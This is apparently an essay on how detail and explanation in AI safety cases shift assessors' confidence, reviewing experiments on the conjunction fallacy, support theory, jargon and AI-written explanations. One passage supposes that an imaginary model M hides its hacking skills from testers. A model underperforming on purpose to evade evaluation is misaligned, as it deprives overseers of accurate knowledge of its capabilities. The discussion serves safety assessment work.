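Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found this mistake in many settings. In their most famous problem, they described Linda as a single, outspoken and very bright philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank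 teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. When they left out the personality sketch and described her only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone avoided the mistake. The extra detail appealed to people because it fitted what they already knew about Linda.

Detail also appeals to people when it supplies a cause. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey of men, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer is wrong, but 58% chose it. The researchers then asked other students a version in which Mr. F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated man, Mr. G., was over 55, which removed the link between the two facts. Only 29% of these students made the mistake. The second version contained just as much information, so the amount of detail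 alone does not explain why most of the first group answered wrongly.

Adding a motive can also make an act seem likelier. Students ranked the likely findings of a police investigation into a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling. When one possible finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the finding added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, even though that excludes killings for any other motive. From several such problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a motive makes an act seem likelier if it explains the act well, is fairly likely in itself and isn't the first one a reader would think of. A good threat model tends to supply motives of this kind.

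People who knew the subject well also made this mistake. One problem given to physicians described a patient with a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of physicians ranked the combination of a rare symptom and a typical one as more probable than the rare symptom. Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was easy to see. When the two statements about Linda appeared in a list with six others, doctoral students in decision science did about as badly as undergraduates. In a version that made the comparison obvious, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake, compared with 82% of undergraduates.

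The experiment closest to risk assessment took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, so forecasters judged the more detailed scenario more than three times as likely. The effect was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which forecasters put at 0.22% by itself and 0.36% together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that this was because anyone who imagines such a fall in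 consumption thinks of a price rise anyway.

### Are these answers mistakes?

Gigerenzer (1991) argues that most of the errors reported in this field don't violate probability theory. He draws on the view that probability means how often something happens over many cases, so there is no correct probability that one particular woman is a bank teller.

Participants might also have misunderstood the statements. Next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", "bank teller" could suggest a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by changing the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement. The share of students making the mistake fell, but only to 57%. When students instead chose which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% made the mistake. Misunderstanding therefore probably explains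 some of the mistakes but not most of them.

Tversky and Kahneman also found that people did much better when they estimated how many members of a group fitted each description. In 2001 Kahneman and one of his critics, Ralph Hertwig, tested such questions in joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The effect disappeared under some wordings and persisted under others, and Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about why.

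None of this explains the forecasters' estimates. As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". But for the same reason, no forecaster contradicted himself. Those who read about an invasion of Poland learned of a route to the suspension that the others may not have considered, and may have been right to give a higher figure. If so, the forecasters who saw the short description underestimated the risk, and the added detail helped the others avoid that mistake. A single year can't show which group was better calibrated, because an event with a probability of either 0.14% or 0.47% would almost certainly not happen.

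If a threat model's walkthrough of an attack reminds an assessor of a real danger, her confidence in safety should fall. If it only makes one route to disaster vivid, she may worry too much about that route and neglect others. Neither effect makes her overconfident in safety.

A story about successful safeguards could create unwarranted confidence. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge by scenarios will think a plan more likely to succeed than fail, even when the two are equally probable, if success follows from a series of likely steps and failure could come about in many unlikely ways. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the plan to withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week makes a sensible story, but has only a 22% chance of success. Failure has no comparable story, because it could begin with a missed alert, a holiday weekend or a manager who wants to wait for more data.

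### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general account of why the description of an event changes its apparent probability. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions and not directly to events. Each description has a certain amount of *support*, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that a person can bring to mind. If s stands for support, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is

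P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

*Unpacking* means replacing a general description of an event with a list of its specific forms. According to the theory, the general description has no more support than its specific forms have in total, and often less.

Suppose an assessor is judging whether M will contribute to a serious cyberattack in the next year. The description "a serious attack" has a support of 1 for her, and "no serious attack" has 9, so she puts the risk at 1/10, or 10%. The developer then unpacks the attack into attacks on water companies, power grids, hospitals and anything else, and these have supports of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The total is 2.0 and the judged risk becomes

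2 / (2 + 9) = 18%

Now suppose the developer leaves the attack as a single item and unpacks the safe outcome instead. No serious attack will happen if criminals don't try, if monitoring stops them, if the target's own defences hold, or if something else gets in their way. If this doubles the support for safety to 18, the judged risk falls to

1 / (1 + 18) = 5%

Unpacking both sides would give 2 / (2 + 18), which is 10% again. The assessor has learned nothing new about M in any of these cases.

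*Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* describes two reasons why a list might add support. It may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, such as a hung jury when they are estimating the chance that a defendant avoids a guilty verdict. Or it may simply make familiar possibilities more prominent. A reminder can improve an assessor's estimate, but prominence alone gives her no good reason to change it.

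Support theory explains two of the results with the car. "All other problems" is a general description with little support, and a branch split in two has more support than the same branch left whole. The theory fits less easily with the finding that extra detail beneath a branch made little difference, since a list of faults is also a form of unpacking. Perhaps splitting a branch had more effect because people had to give each half its own number, whereas they gave a single number to a branch with a list of faults beneath it. If so, a form that asks an assessor to score each hazard separately will affect her more than a long description of the hazards will.

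Tversky and Koehler add that unpacking has a weaker effect when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities, and a stronger one when the evidence fits several possibilities at once. For example, evidence that M writes excellent code would fit attacks on both a hospital and a power grid. An assessor who estimated each attack separately might count that evidence several times.

Support theory also implies that an honest hazard analysis can alarm people. Slovic and colleagues imagined an engineer who tries to show that burying nuclear waste in a salt bed is safe by explaining why each way for radioactivity to escape is improbable. They conjectured, without experimental evidence, that his audience might leave thinking they hadn't realised so many things could go wrong.

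### Lists that make an event seem less likely

Later experiments showed that unpacking doesn't always raise an estimate. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that listing typical examples had no effect, while listing untypical ones lowered the estimate. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from disease, although both phrases cover every disease. Support theory in its original form can't explain this. Perhaps people let the examples define the category, and take "any other disease" to mean other diseases of roughly that kind.

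Unusual examples are the clearest way in which a longer list of hazards could create unwarranted confidence. If a threat model for M covers "attacks on satellite ground stations, canal locks or any other critical infrastructure", an assessor might judge such an attack less likely than if it said only "attacks on critical infrastructure", because the examples draw her attention away from power and water. This can happen unintentionally, since specialists often find the strange cases more interesting than the ordinary ones and may assume that everyone already has the ordinary ones in mind.

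Even well-chosen detail can lower an estimate. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which unpacking an event often made it seem less likely, especially when people could easily have thought of the details themselves. The paper's explanation is that a longer description is harder to take in, and people treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. An expert who already knows every hazard on a list gains no reminders from it, so the list could lower her estimate of the risk overall.

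Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, identified conditions in which people's separate probabilities for a complete set of possibilities added up to less than 100%. They attribute both this and the more familiar totals above 100% partly to differences in how people bring supporting evidence to mind. A regulator therefore couldn't correct for unpacking by reducing every estimate by a fixed percentage, because the direction of the error varies.

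### Hazards, safeguards and response plans

These experiments suggest that the effect of detail in a safety argument depends mainly on what the detail is about. The table compares how several additions would probably change an assessor's confidence in safety with how they should change it.

| What the author adds | Probable effect on confidence in safety | Effect it ought to have |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard that the assessor had overlooked | Lowers it | Lower it, unless the argument shows that the hazard is under control |
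| More examples of a hazard already on the list | Little effect | None, unless some are new to her |
| Separate scores for two halves of one hazard | Lowers it | None |
| Unusual hazards, followed by "or any other" | May raise it | None, or lower it if some are new to her |
| Safeguards that could each stop an attack alone | Raises it | Raise it if she hadn't counted them and there is evidence that they work |
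| A story in which every step of a response plan succeeds | Raises it | None, or lower it if she hadn't realised how many steps had to work |

Most of these predictions come from experiments in which people spent a few minutes judging a car, a stranger or a distant political event. An assessor who studies a safety case for weeks may correct some of her first impressions, and nobody in these experiments had to defend an estimate to colleagues. The predictions about safeguards are the least certain, since nobody in the experiments judged a safeguard. They rest on the assumption that people judge descriptions of safety the same way they judge descriptions of harm.

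If that assumption is right, authors can change an assessor's confidence considerably by choosing what to describe in detail. In the support theory example, she would judge the risk to be 5% if a developer listed M's safeguards one by one and mentioned attacks only in general terms, and 18% if a critic did the reverse, though neither would have said anything false. She could protect herself by asking both to describe the hazards and safeguards in equal detail, and by adding anything she can think of that is missing from both lists.

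## Experiments on longer explanations and added information

The experiments on fault trees and scenarios measured how a description changes people's estimates, but they could rarely show whose estimate was closest to the truth. Other experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can compare people's confidence with their accuracy. In most of these, extra information or a longer explanation raised confidence without making people much more accurate, though a few kinds of detail helped people catch mistakes.

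### More information, little more accuracy

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people the life story of a real young man in four instalments. Eight were clinical psychologists and the others were psychology students. After each instalment, the readers answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the man's attitudes and behaviour, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Every question had five options, so guessing would have scored 20%.

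| Latest instalment | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A few lines on his age, job and background | 26.0% | 33.2% |
| Childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% |
| High school and college | 28.4% | 46.0% |
| Army service and later life | 27.8% | 52.8% |

The readers were overconfident by 7 percentage points at the start and by 25 at the end. They also became less willing to change their answers, altering about 13 of the 25 after the second instalment but only about 8 after the fourth. The new facts seem mostly to have strengthened an impression the readers had already formed. All the questions were about one man, and if he was unusual, even a good psychologist might have done badly. That would explain the low scores but not the rising confidence.

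Collins's teaching notes, *Additional information*, describe a similar pattern among professional horse-racing handicappers, whose accuracy stayed at 17% while their confidence rose from 24% to over 30% once they had 40 facts.

*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three later studies in which extra information again raised confidence more than accuracy. According to the psychologist Art Markman, the judges in one study were experts on college football. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for their limited ability to use the extra facts. For example, a football expert who can compare two teams' records in her head can't weigh thirty statistics at once, but she feels as confident as if she could.

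Extra information can even make people less accurate. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked people to predict the results of professional basketball games. All participants saw statistics such as win records and the half-time score, and half also saw the teams' names. The names made basketball fans more confident and less accurate, partly because the fans backed familiar teams against the statistical odds. When fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less and still believed the names had helped them.

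A team's name can be useful, since it could remind a fan of an injured player. But it did harm because people gave it weight that they should have given to the statistics. An assessor could make the same mistake if she read in a safety case that a famous security firm had tested the imaginary model M, and then paid less attention to what the firm had found.

People in these studies received additional evidence, so some increase in confidence would have been reasonable if they had used it well. But they wrongly assumed that their judgement had improved as much as their knowledge.

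More information can also lower confidence if it gives the other side of the question. Temple Law's *Of Course Half the Information Is Enough* describes an experiment in which people decided whether two schools should merge. Some read only the arguments for merging, some read only the arguments against, and a control group read both. The people who read one side were at first significantly more confident than the control group. Adding the strongest evidence against a safety case's conclusion might therefore make an assessor less confident, even though it makes the safety case longer.

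### Explaining a conclusion and explaining a mechanism

When people are asked to explain why something might be true, or to imagine that it is, they usually become more confident that it is true. Derek Koehler reviewed experiments showing this effect in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argues that, to do the task, people temporarily assume the possibility is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. Any task that makes them do this should therefore raise their confidence.

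According to Hirt and Markman, the effect also occurs with future events chosen by the experimenter, so people don't need to hold the belief beforehand. Receiving an explanation seems to have a similar effect to writing one. Tešić and Hahn say research has consistently found that giving people an explanation for an event raises their confidence in it.

This is a problem for safety cases because writing one means explaining why a system is safe, which can take months. An assessor who works through the argument may also spend hours supposing that its claims are true. If Koehler is right, the assessor could offset the effect by explaining in detail how M might be dangerous, which would make her more inclined to believe that it is.

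Giving reasons doesn't necessarily improve a judgement. An article in the magazine *Significance* describes an experiment by Halberstadt and Levine in which some basketball fans analysed their reasons before picking winners. They picked 65.2% correctly, compared with 70.4% for fans who didn't analyse their reasons. The betting market's favourites won 78.1% of the time.

An experiment by Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that trying to explain how something works can reduce people's confidence that they understand it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of them worked, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, presumably because many of them found that they couldn't give the explanation. People overestimated their understanding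 of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This overestimation is called the *illusion of explanatory depth*, and other researchers have since reported it in experts as well as novices.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things. Someone who fails to explain a zip may therefore become more modest in general, rather than discover a particular gap in their knowledge. The wording of the question matters too. When someone asks how a phone connects to a speaker, people may think of which buttons to press. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* found that people rate their understanding lower when the question is clearly about the mechanism.

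Koehler's review and Rozenblit and Keil's experiment have compatible results, because Koehler's concerns belief in a claim and Rozenblit and Keil's concerns people's ratings of their own understanding. Suppose one engineer writes a page on why M's monitoring system will stop cyberattacks. She will look for reasons that it works, and will probably end up more convinced. Another engineer, who has to describe what the system does from a criminal's first request until the company closes the account, may realise that he doesn't know what happens if the criminal spreads requests over five accounts. Both documents add detail to the safety case, but the second is more likely to reduce unwarranted confidence. People who lose confidence in their understanding should also lose confidence in the claims that depend on it, but Rozenblit and Keil didn't test whether they do.

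### Technical language that hides a gap

In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. They started with circular explanations, which only restate the fact they are meant to explain. One example was that some sweets give off light when crushed because crushing them can produce light. A second version of this explanation added jargon about colliding charged leptons and electromagnetic waves.

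Cruz and Lombrozo found that people were more satisfied with circular explanations when they contained jargon, by 0.80 points on the rating scale in one experiment. People assumed that the technical terms, even made-up ones, filled a gap they could see when the jargon was absent.

Jargon didn't make complete explanations more satisfying, and people liked them less when it replaced plain words. Circular explanations with jargon also scored about a point lower than complete explanations rated by other participants, so people could still tell good explanations from bad ones to some extent. All these ratings measured satisfaction, and someone can find an explanation satisfying without being sure it is true.

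Cruz and Lombrozo also found two ways to reduce the effect. One was to ask a follow-up question that readers could answer only if the explanation had been complete. The other was to have people write their own explanation, after which they rated circular explanations with jargon 0.42 points lower and those without jargon 0.13 points higher.

### Longer explanations of the same answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied the length of AI models' explanations while keeping the answers the same. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The models wrote each explanation after choosing the answer, just as people often write safety cases to defend a conclusion that is already fixed.

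In the experiment on length, 179 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers combined three lengths of explanation (long, short or none) with three levels of stated certainty (sure, somewhat sure or not sure). Depending on the model, the median length was between 64 and 115 words for the long explanations and between 24 and 34 for the short ones. When there was no explanation, a nine-word sentence gave the answer and the level of certainty.

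Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones. The Bayes factor for this difference was 25, meaning the results were 25 times as probable if length affects confidence as if it doesn't. The Bayes factor for short explanations compared with none was above 100. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, so these figures don't imply that adding a short explanation affects confidence more than lengthening an existing one.

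The explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination, the chance that a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where guessing would score 0.5. The Bayes factor was 0.23, moderate evidence of no real difference. The added text made people more like the imaginary assessor B, who was very confident about everything.

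Both figures are probably lower than they would be in normal use, because the researchers assigned the words "sure" and "not sure" regardless of whether the answer was right, and participants trusted those words. Other participants, who saw the models' ordinary explanations, scored about 0.59 or 0.60, which is still poor.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and used length as a sign of quality. This habit may often serve them well, but it failed here because the models wrote long explanations by default and short ones when told to use as few words as possible. A developer who chooses the length of a safety case can likewise make length a poor guide to quality.

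These models are much weaker than today's, and a reader who trusted a current model on the same questions would be right more often. But the experiment is about how people react to explanations, and there is no reason to think that this has changed. The researchers also chose questions that the models often got wrong. GPT-4o answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. Participants used to good answers from AI could therefore have had a sensible reason for their overconfidence. This doesn't affect the comparison between long and short explanations, because the researchers balanced the lengths across the same questions.

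### Saying how sure you are

Stated certainty strongly affected confidence. For all three models, Bayes factors were above 100 for every comparison between neighbouring levels of stated certainty. Steyvers and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

They measured the result partly by *calibration error*. To calculate it, they sorted participants' ratings into bands, such as 80% to 100%, and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were correct:

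calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of ratings in the band) × |average confidence − share correct|

If someone's confidence ratings average 90% on half of her answers and only 60% of those answers are right, the gap for that half is 30 percentage points. If her ratings average 50% on the other half and 50% are right, the gap is zero. Her calibration error is the weighted average of the two gaps, 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0, or 15 percentage points.

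| Model that gave the answers | Calibration error: ordinary explanations | Calibration error: matched wording | Discrimination: ordinary explanations | Discrimination: matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 points | 15.0 points | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 29.1 points | 22.5 points | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 16.5 points | 11.1 points | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The researchers took the ratings from the length experiment and kept only those where the wording happened to match, so no participant saw a full set of matched explanations. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger than it would with new participants. But the improvement doesn't depend entirely on that choice, since discrimination for GPT-3.5 averaged 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried. Another 81 participants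 saw the ordinary explanations rewritten to sound more or less sure, and the results were similar.

This suggests that a safety case should state how confident its authors are in each claim, especially where they have doubts. But the method worked because the models' internal confidence was informative, with discrimination of about 0.75 to 0.78. Developers have no comparable record of being right about the safety of their models. Participants also believed the phrase "I am sure" even when the researchers had assigned it arbitrarily, so an author who wrote it after every claim might persuade an assessor just as easily.

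### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of detail in one experiment. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from an imaginary AI model called Theta. Some answers were wrong, some came with an explanation, and some with links to sources. The researchers measured how much people relied on Theta's answers when giving their own.

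Explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong answers, so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Both additions made people more confident in their final answers.

People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or there was none. This supports advocates of written safety arguments, who expect explicit reasoning to expose mistakes. The evidence is limited because only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The contradictions also arose naturally instead of being planted at random, so those three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. Developers also edit their safety cases carefully before an assessor sees them.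 If an editor removes a contradiction by deleting one of the two statements without finding out which is true, the assessor loses a useful warning.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written explanations on AI models rather than people, and its results are more mixed. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of up to 200 words for a program's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity consumption. The same two models then judged the forecasts with or without the explanations. In the main comparisons, the judges always had the figures that the explanations described, so the explanations added text but almost no evidence.

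In the first four of five experiments, the explanations didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Their effect on confidence was small and inconsistent. In the first experiment, average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.81 to 3.92, which was not statistically significant. In the second, it rose from 3.81 to 3.95, a statistically significant increase. Judges in the second experiment who saw an explanation for a different week's forecast averaged 3.90, just short of a significant increase. Confidence barely changed in the other three experiments. These results are too weak to support Lukassen and colleagues' conclusion that explanations inflate confidence whatever their content.

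Their last experiment found a clearer effect. The researchers gave the forecasting program false figures for past consumption, too low in winter and too high in summer, and asked the judges which forecasts were unreliable. The judges flagged 30% of the forecasts made from false figures when they saw no explanations, but only 15% when they did. With explanations, they also wrongly flagged fewer of the good forecasts, about 2% instead of 5%. The explanations therefore made the judges more willing to trust any forecast, and may not have made them worse at telling good from bad. This extra trust is still dangerous if missing a bad forecast does much more harm than a false alarm, as it usually does in safety work.

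AI models may not react to text as people do, so this study is relevant to safety arguments mainly when developers use AI to review them.

### Expert assessors with weeks to read

Steyvers and colleagues paid people $8, at about $12 an hour, to judge and answer 40 multiple-choice questions, so each question took about a minute. An assessor with several weeks can check a safety case's references and compare its chapters. Superficial reading should be less of a problem for her, and the case's length will probably influence her less. But she may not use all that time. In *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2018), people predicted how many paintings they would need to see before forming an opinion. People who did the task made up their minds after far fewer.

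Expertise offers limited protection. Oskamp's clinicians, the handicappers and the football experts all judged matters close to their own work. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at spotting wrong answers, though few had specialist training. They also cite an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues in which researchers at an AI conference rated peer reviews of scientific papers, and gave longer reviews higher ratings even when the extra text added nothing. This task is closer to an assessor's job than a trivia question is, but the researchers were rating the quality of a review, not deciding whether a claim was true.

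The jargon experiments tested laypeople, whereas a specialist would notice a circular explanation in her own field. But a safety case for M might cover hacking, statistics and the inner workings of neural networks, and hardly anyone is an expert in all three. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, warns that scientists who trust a source's authority may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. For an assessor, this risk is greatest in the chapters furthest from her own expertise.

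An assessor's greatest advantage is that she can ask for evidence. Unlike Oskamp's readers, who had to take whatever came in the next instalment, she can request the particular fact that would change her mind, such as whether anyone tested M on industrial controllers. The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment gave people a limited way to do this, and it helped them. But links help only if people click on them, and Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which participants rarely did.

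An assessor can also use the remedy from the experiments on zips and jargon. After reading how M's safeguards work, she could put the document away and write down, step by step, how they would stop a patient criminal. If she can only repeat the developer's technical terms for a step, she should ask the developer what happens at that step before deciding how confident to be.

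## Studies of people who write and assess safety arguments

Few participants in the experiments described so far had ever written or assessed a safety argument. Researchers studying people who do this work professionally have mostly asked for their opinions. A few experiments have tested the judgement of students, analysts and engineers on related tasks, but none isolates the effect of detail.

### How practitioners review safety cases

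For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine people with 6 to 25 years' experience, including two assessors from a US federal certifying agency. Seven valued safety cases because a clear structure helps developers and assessors discuss the argument. Three thought that writing one makes a team more rigorous. A safety analyst described noticing an assumption as he wrote it down and then wondering whether there was any evidence for it, which is the effect that advocates of written safety arguments hope for.

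The interviewees' biggest complaint was that large safety cases are hard to navigate and understand, especially as diagrams. Some also worried that manufacturers, who choose what to argue, could overlook or omit hazards. Four people nevertheless found the diagrams easy to understand, and one assessor said, "You can easily build it in your brain." An interview can't establish whether the assessor understood the argument well or overestimated their understanding, as people did with zips before they tried to explain them.

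Some assessors have to find the safety argument before they can judge it. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes reviewers doing "industrial archaeology", the field's term for extracting claims and evidence from documents that can run to hundreds of pages. People who write safety arguments may also assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do. Assessors who spend most of their time working out what the argument is have less time to look for mistakes in it.

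All 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed had used review by colleagues or independent experts to gain confidence in a safety case. But only five described checking, step by step, whether the supporting claims justify each conclusion. They usually contrasted this with weaker reviews that check spelling or notation. One practitioner was uncomfortable with how much trust people place in review.

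Twelve of the 19 gave compliance with a standard, regulation or contract as a reason for writing safety cases. Only six had used an assessment of confidence to support a decision to deploy, while 14 had used one to communicate with managers, customers or other interested people. If a safety case mainly has to satisfy a standard, its author has a reason to add whatever the standard mentions, whether or not it would change an assessor's mind.

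### Credit for answering doubts

Twelve of the practitioners had used defeaters, and they generally found them valuable. They were less sure when to stop looking for defeaters, or what to do with one after someone had answered it. Diemert and colleagues describe two views in the field. Some people think answering a defeater only restores the confidence the argument deserved before anyone raised it, while others think an argument that has survived a challenge deserves extra confidence. Supporters of the second view have proposed recording how many of the defeaters the author has resolved, for example 8 out of 10.

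Extra confidence makes sense if the test could have given the opposite result. Suppose the testers suspect that the imaginary model M is hiding its hacking skills. If they run a new test that would probably reveal such skills and find none, the assessor has some reason to be more confident that M lacks them.

However, authors can often turn a claim into a defeater just by rewording it. For example, an author can change "Monitoring detects attacks within a day" to "Monitoring might take longer than a day" and then answer that doubt with the same test result. An author who did this with 20 claims could report that the team had resolved all 20 doubts. Diemert and colleagues warn that such rewording might artificially increase confidence. They don't report a case in which it misled an assessor, but an assessor who counted resolved doubts could mistake a finer breakdown for additional evidence.

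AI can now produce many defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a safety case. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-written defeaters for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from damage. Human reviewers scored each component of a defeater 0 if it was missing, 1 if generic and 2 if specific and reasonable. These scores could help an assessor ignore empty doubts, but nobody measured whether reading the defeaters improved anyone's judgement of the safety case.

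### Why opinions about a method are weak evidence

In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence*, Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues (2014) developed a tool that combines an assessor's answers to questions about a piece of evidence into an overall level of confidence. They showed safety practitioners a short presentation and a demonstration video, then gave them a questionnaire. Six of the nine who replied agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments. Graydon and Holloway cite a later count of 21 experts, of whom four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight were neutral.

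The method's worked example contains an error, which shows how little such approval can establish. In the example, the tool spreads an assessor's confidence in a hazard log, the document in which engineers record the hazards they have found, over five categories. It puts 9.9% on "medium", 45.2% on "high" and 28.1% on "very high", and the remaining 16.8% represents her uncertainty. Nair and colleagues intend to report the median category, which is "high", but they report "medium". They seem to have put the five percentages in order (0, 0, 9.9, 28.1 and 45.2) and taken the middle one, instead of finding the category in the middle of the distribution. The mistake understates confidence here, but it could overstate it with other answers. Five of the nine respondents strongly agreed that the results were easy to interpret, but they were filling in a questionnaire about a video and had no particular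 reason to check the arithmetic.

Graydon and Holloway give two general reasons for discounting the survey. First, respondents sometimes give the answers they think the researchers want, and Nair and colleagues don't describe any attempt to hide what they hoped to find. Second, the respondents had no data on whether the method works, and that may depend on details such as an analyst's skill in choosing weights. Experience is a poor substitute for such data, since accidents are rare and even people who do get results can misjudge what helped them, as the basketball fans did.

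Unfavourable opinions deserve the same caution. Thirteen of Diemert and colleagues' 19 practitioners had a negative view of methods that calculate confidence as a number, but 11 of the 13 had never used one on a real system, and another had not heard of such methods until the interviewer explained them. One practitioner objected that a baseless number is worse than none, because people who trust numbers elsewhere in engineering will trust this one too. The argument is sensible, and the counterexamples that Graydon and Holloway constructed support it much better than the number of practitioners with a negative view does.

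AI safety researchers disagree similarly about safety cases. Joshua Clymer, first author of the 2024 framework *Safety Cases*, expects most of their value to come from making researchers think more clearly. He says working on them drew his attention to failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur after deployment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects the opposite effect, for the reason given in Redwood's essay on risk reports. Both prefer risk reports for now, Clymer partly because safety cases take more work and have less political support. A third researcher, who answered anonymously, thinks safety cases should probably be a priority because the burden of proof should fall on developers. These arguments concern incentives and politics as much as accuracy, so even unanimous agreement would not show that safety cases make assessors better calibrated.

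Practitioners report more reliably on things they can observe directly, such as how long a method takes or which mistakes it uncovered. The safety analyst who told Cheng and colleagues that writing an argument exposed an unsupported assumption was describing his own experience. It is still unclear how often this happens, and how often the same work reassures people about a false claim.

### Notation and repeated judgements

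*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the notation authors use influences the structure of their argument. Its abstract gives neither the design nor the result. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), Hobbs cites the paper as "some evidence" that the popular Goal Structuring Notation leads to confirmation bias. This notation presents a safety case as a diagram of claims, reasoning and evidence. Hobbs's explanation is that an engineer using it sets out to find an argument that the system is safe.

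If that explanation is right, the problem comes mainly from asking engineers to prove safety, since an engineer doing so in plain prose would have the same motive. Hobbs's employer, the software company BlackBerry QNX, kept the notation but began asking engineers to argue that its product was unsafe, and found problems it had previously missed. A one-line summary doesn't give enough detail to show how large the effect of notation was, and a biased structure would not necessarily make an assessor overconfident.

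Cyra and Górski studied how assessors judge arguments while developing their formula for combining confidence, in an experiment that Graydon and Holloway describe. Thirty-one master's students, in three groups of about ten, each used a five-point scale to judge how strongly the premises of short argument steps supported their conclusions. They later judged the same conclusions again, with the same premise ratings.

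The researchers measured consistency by squaring each student's rating changes, averaging the squares and taking the square root. A student would score 0.63 by moving two in every five ratings by one category and leaving the rest unchanged, or 1 by moving every rating by one category. The results ranged from 0.62 to 1.03, depending on the type of argument step. The students were therefore quite inconsistent even when judging a single step, and they would probably have found a full safety case harder.

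Inconsistent ratings make casual comparisons unreliable. If a regulator gives a short safety case "medium" confidence and then gives a long one "high", the difference could be the kind that appears when someone rates the same argument twice. Inconsistent ratings aren't necessarily overconfident, though, because they may be right on average.

Cyra and Górski also compared the students' ratings with their formula's results and found that the two differed by 0.66 to 1.10 categories. This difference measures how closely the formula agrees with the students. They called it a measure of accuracy, but the formula and the students could both be wrong about the argument. Graydon and Holloway point out that Cyra and Górski may also have made the agreement look better by using the same ratings to set the formula's parameters and to test it.

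### Giving less weight to unwelcome evidence

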